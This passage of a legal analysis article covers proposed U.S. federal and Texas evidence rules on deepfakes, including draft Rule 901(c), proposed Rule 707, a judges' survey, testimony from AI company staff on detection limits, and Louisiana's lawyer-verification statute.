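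The Texas task force called its January 2024 proposals tentative and said its members had not reached a consensus on them, which is another reason not to attribute them to Browning. It issued its year-end report in June, at the end of his time as chair. According to the Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee, one of the report's fifteen recommendations was that two rules committees address whether the Texas Rules of Evidence need changes to deal with deepfakes and AI-manipulated evidence.

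In July 2024, the Supreme Court of Texas (2024) asked its advisory committee whether to amend Texas Rule of Evidence 901 and Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13, which covers signed court filings. In August, a subcommittee that included Browning for this topic advised against changing Rule 13, partly because other courts' rules on disclosing the use of AI had proved impractical. It was more worried about the evidence rules, which it said "fail to consider these unprecedented factors." It recommended sending possible amendments to Rules 901 and 902 to the State Bar's evidence committee for comment before the advisory committee decided.

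The subcommittee relied heavily on the federal debate because key Texas rules mirror the federal ones. In March 2025, the Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee still had a federal evidence report on its agenda. Browning sat on the subcommittee, but he may not have agreed with everything in its memo.

### The federal proposals

Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that the federal Advisory Committee discussed proposals in April 2024, including one from Grimm and Grossman. One of its two parts, described in Taft's *Addressing Challenges of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, would amend Rule 901(b)(9) to require a party openly offering AI output to show that the output is valid and reliable, not just accurate.

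The other part was a new Rule 901(c) for suspected fakes. Under the 2024 version, the challenger would first have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. To get it admitted, the proponent would then have to show that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the challenger. This second step is much harder on the proponent than Rule 403, which favors admission. It is also a little odd, because a video has little value as proof once the judge has found that it is probably fake.

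Delfino would have the judge decide authenticity under Rule 104(a), so the proponent would have to show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. In its simplest form, this would burden every proponent, including those whose recordings nobody seriously disputes. Delfino (2025) sent the committee a revised version that she says balances rigorous authentication against the burdens on litigants. She argues that existing methods, including witness testimony and metadata checks, may miss AI manipulation.

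The committee's draft Rule 901(c) borrows from both. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the version that Capra, the committee's reporter, set out in a memo of September 15, 2026. A challenger who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present enough evidence to support a finding that it did, the same low standard that Rule 901(a) sets for the proponent. If the challenger meets it, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The jury can still reject an item that meets this test.

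The draft would also require reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge orders otherwise. It would not apply to a party who offers a recording to prove that it is a deepfake, as the victim of a voice-cloning scam might.

The draft's scope has changed since 2024. A draft note before the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) that November covered audio and video altered by "artificial intelligence," which it defined as software doing what people once thought required human intelligence. That definition could arguably include the automatic sharpening in an ordinary phone camera. The current draft covers only generative AI, but it applies to documents and anything else offered under Rules 901 or 902, as well as audio and video.

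Capra has proposed listing in the committee note some facts that could support the challenger's first showing:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- a copy offered without the native file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronization
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
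- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Most of these concern the file's history, so a challenger could use them against a fake that looks and sounds perfect. The one about the proponent's use of AI tools seems weak, because so many honest people use them. Honest people also often lack the native file, because they lose phones and save videos from messaging apps.

The draft note says testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool even someone who was there. This makes sense for a relative who recognizes a cloned voice, but it seems too strict for the driver who says she downloaded the clip from her own doorbell camera. She may be lying, but she is unlikely to be mistaken about that, and judges assess witnesses' honesty all the time. In a case like *Amyda*, where a woman's testimony was the main proof that the video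 was real, the draft could keep the video out if the defendant had some evidence of fabrication.

### A recording that is 40 percent likely to be genuine

Suppose a woman offers as evidence a voicemail in which her former husband seems to threaten her, and his sister identifies the voice. He produces phone records that show no such call. The judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the message is genuine and a 60 percent chance that someone cloned the former husband's voice, but also thinks a reasonable jury could believe the sister.

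Under Rule 901(a), the jury hears the voicemail unless the judge excludes it under Rule 403. Under Grimm and Grossman's text, the husband has met his burden because the judge thinks the message is probably fake. The wife must then show that its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect. Most judges would probably exclude it, though the text does not require them to.

Under draft Rule 901(c), his phone records are probably enough for the first step, because they are independent evidence that contradicts the voicemail. The wife must then persuade the judge that the voicemail is more than 50 percent likely to be genuine. The judge puts the likelihood at only 40 percent, so the judge must exclude the voicemail.

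If he offers no evidence, and the judge's doubts come only from the wife's evasive answers about how she saved the message, neither version of Rule 901(c) takes effect. The jury then hears a voicemail that the judge thinks is probably fake. Only a rule like Delfino's, which puts the burden on the proponent from the start, would keep it out.

| Rule or proposal | Challenger's first burden | Proponent's burden | Result at 40 percent | Same, but challenger offers no evidence |
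|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a) | None | Enough for a jury to find it authentic | Admitted | Admitted |
| Grimm and Grossman's 901(c), 2024 | More likely than not fake or altered | Value outweighs prejudice | Probably excluded | Admitted |
| Rule 104(a) for authenticity | None | More likely than not authentic | Excluded | Excluded |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a jury to find AI fabrication | More likely than not authentic | Excluded | Admitted |

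The judge decides whether each burden has been met, and Rule 403 remains available in every row.

The two versions of Rule 901(c) differ most when the judge cannot tell whether a recording is genuine. If the voicemail is equally likely to be genuine or fake, the jury hears it under Grimm and Grossman's text, because the husband has not shown that it is probably fake. Under the draft, he needs only some evidence that it is fake, and the judge then excludes it because the wife has not shown that it is probably genuine. As fakes improve, judges will more often be unable to tell, so which side has the burden of proof may matter more than the exact wording of either test.

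### Why proposed Rule 707 does not cover hidden fakes

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone knows a machine produced. Suppose the driver's lawyer runs her doorbell clip through a program that calculates the other car's speed as 52 miles an hour, and offers that number without calling an engineer. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability test for expert witnesses, so the lawyer would have to show that the program uses reliable methods and applied them reliably to the clip.

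If she instead uses AI to fabricate the clip, she will call it a recording from her camera, and nobody will have reason to apply Rule 707 unless the deception comes out. Testing the software wouldn't help, because it may have worked perfectly and produced exactly the crash she asked for. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) therefore treated reliability and authenticity separately, with Rule 707 for reliability and a possible amendment on authenticity held in reserve for deepfakes.

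Rule 707 would also affect the existing rules on authentication. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the committee does not intend parties to use Rule 901(b)(9), the easier route, for AI output covered by Rule 707. The new rule would not cover simple machines such as electric scales.

### Whether to wait

The committee is waiting mainly because it has seen few cases. Testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) in January cited a memo in which Capra said he had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. He wrote the memo for the November 2025 meeting. *Mendones* came out shortly before that meeting, but state trial court rulings rarely appear in published case reports.

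A survey of judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, supports the same conclusion. Of the 931 judges who responded, only 15, less than 2 percent, said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen it once. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the survey that an unsupported objection would fail in most federal courtrooms. If so, many judges already require something like the draft's first step, and the main change would be the higher burden on the proponent.

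Riana Pfefferkorn has argued since 2020 that the existing authentication requirements are enough and that a higher bar for video would do more harm than good. In June 2026, Starling Lab reported that courts seemed to be coping under the current rules, and that she was still concerned, among other things, that new verification technology could worsen disparities. A litigant with an old phone may have no credentials to attach to a genuine video, and a judge who gets used to seeing credentials could start to distrust recordings without them.

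Grimm is partly on the other side of this debate. He told Law360 in 2024 that the judiciary was right to move carefully but that some change was necessary, because there had never been fake evidence "that so many people could produce so convincingly." But he and Grossman co-wrote *Deepfakes in Court*, which argues for managing with the existing rules. The two positions are compatible if a new rule would mainly help judges who don't understand the technology. Mitchell reports that the Berkeley law professor Rebecca Wexler, who once criticized an amendment specific to generative AI, now favors one.

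The best reply to the case for waiting is that undetected fakes can't be counted. The survey counted challenges, so it would have missed any deepfake that no one questioned. It also covered only federal judges, and Brinsa reports that a Virginia state judge has described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. But a federal amendment would not bind state family courts unless their states copied it, so fakes in those courts are a stronger argument for changing state rules than federal ones.

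The survey did turn up one harmful fabrication, the Texas informant's fake evidence, which got an innocent person indicted. Nobody has shown that AI made the material. Brinsa recounts that the government later had the case dismissed, with no explanation on the docket, and that the committee learned of the fabrication from a judge's survey response.

This is good evidence that counts of known deepfakes miss some, but it is weak support for draft Rule 901(c). Apart from privilege, the rules of evidence do not apply to grand juries, so no version of Rule 901 would have prevented the indictment. At a trial, the accused would have needed evidence that generative AI was involved to trigger the draft's higher burden, which would not have applied if the informant had used ordinary editing software or hired an actor. A rule covering any fabrication would avoid that problem, but it would also let parties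 demand extra proof for the kinds of forgery that courts have handled for generations.

### What OpenAI and Meta told the committee

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe a scientific method of detecting them would exist. She said there is no universal way to check content because each company has its own watermarks, hidden signals in AI-made files. She expected the systems to improve but never become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media and that this output takes little time or money to make.

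IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with this warning. Brinsa calls it an honest assessment but a prediction rather than proof, and notes that both speakers have worked on systems for labeling AI-made media. Their employers may benefit if courts rely on such labels. Still, the warning fits what courts already know about detection software, and it would be strange for an AI company to exaggerate this problem to judges.

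If Anderson is right, better fakes are harder to challenge under draft Rule 901(c), because its first step requires the challenger to produce evidence of fabrication. A forger careful enough to avoid odd metadata and poor sound might face only Rule 901(a), rather than the higher burden a clumsy forger would face. The husband with the cloned voicemail would then depend on outside evidence, such as his phone records.

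The second step has a similar problem for honest proponents, who would need to show where a file came from. Brinsa points out that somebody else often owns that record. The driver can ask her camera company for its server logs, but a bystander who filmed the crash on a phone that has since broken may have only her own testimony.

### Where the federal drafts stand

Neither proposal has become law. In 2025, the committee chose not to publish draft Rule 901(c) for comment. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee wanted a text ready for quick use if problems arose. Having a draft ready saves the time needed to write one, but a federal evidence rule normally takes more than two years to take effect after publication.

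In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) said that draft Rule 901(c) had been prepared but not approved, and postponed the question until the autumn. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, thought a year's delay was reasonable if it meant getting the rule right. Capra's September version was still labeled a working draft, and Brinsa reported five days after the October meeting that the committee had not approved it.

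Proposed Rule 707 got further before it stalled. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* recommended no action on it for the time being. The committee had revised the text and planned to study it further, along with deepfakes, at its October meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving closer to shelving the AI rules project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

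Louisiana has instead regulated lawyers. Its House Bill 178, in force since August 1, 2025, amended the state's Code of Civil Procedure to require an attorney to "exercise reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence." The National Law Review calls it the first statewide framework for AI-generated evidence. A lawyer can often meet the duty easily by requesting the original file from the client and asking how it was made. But the duty would not have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, because they represented themselves.
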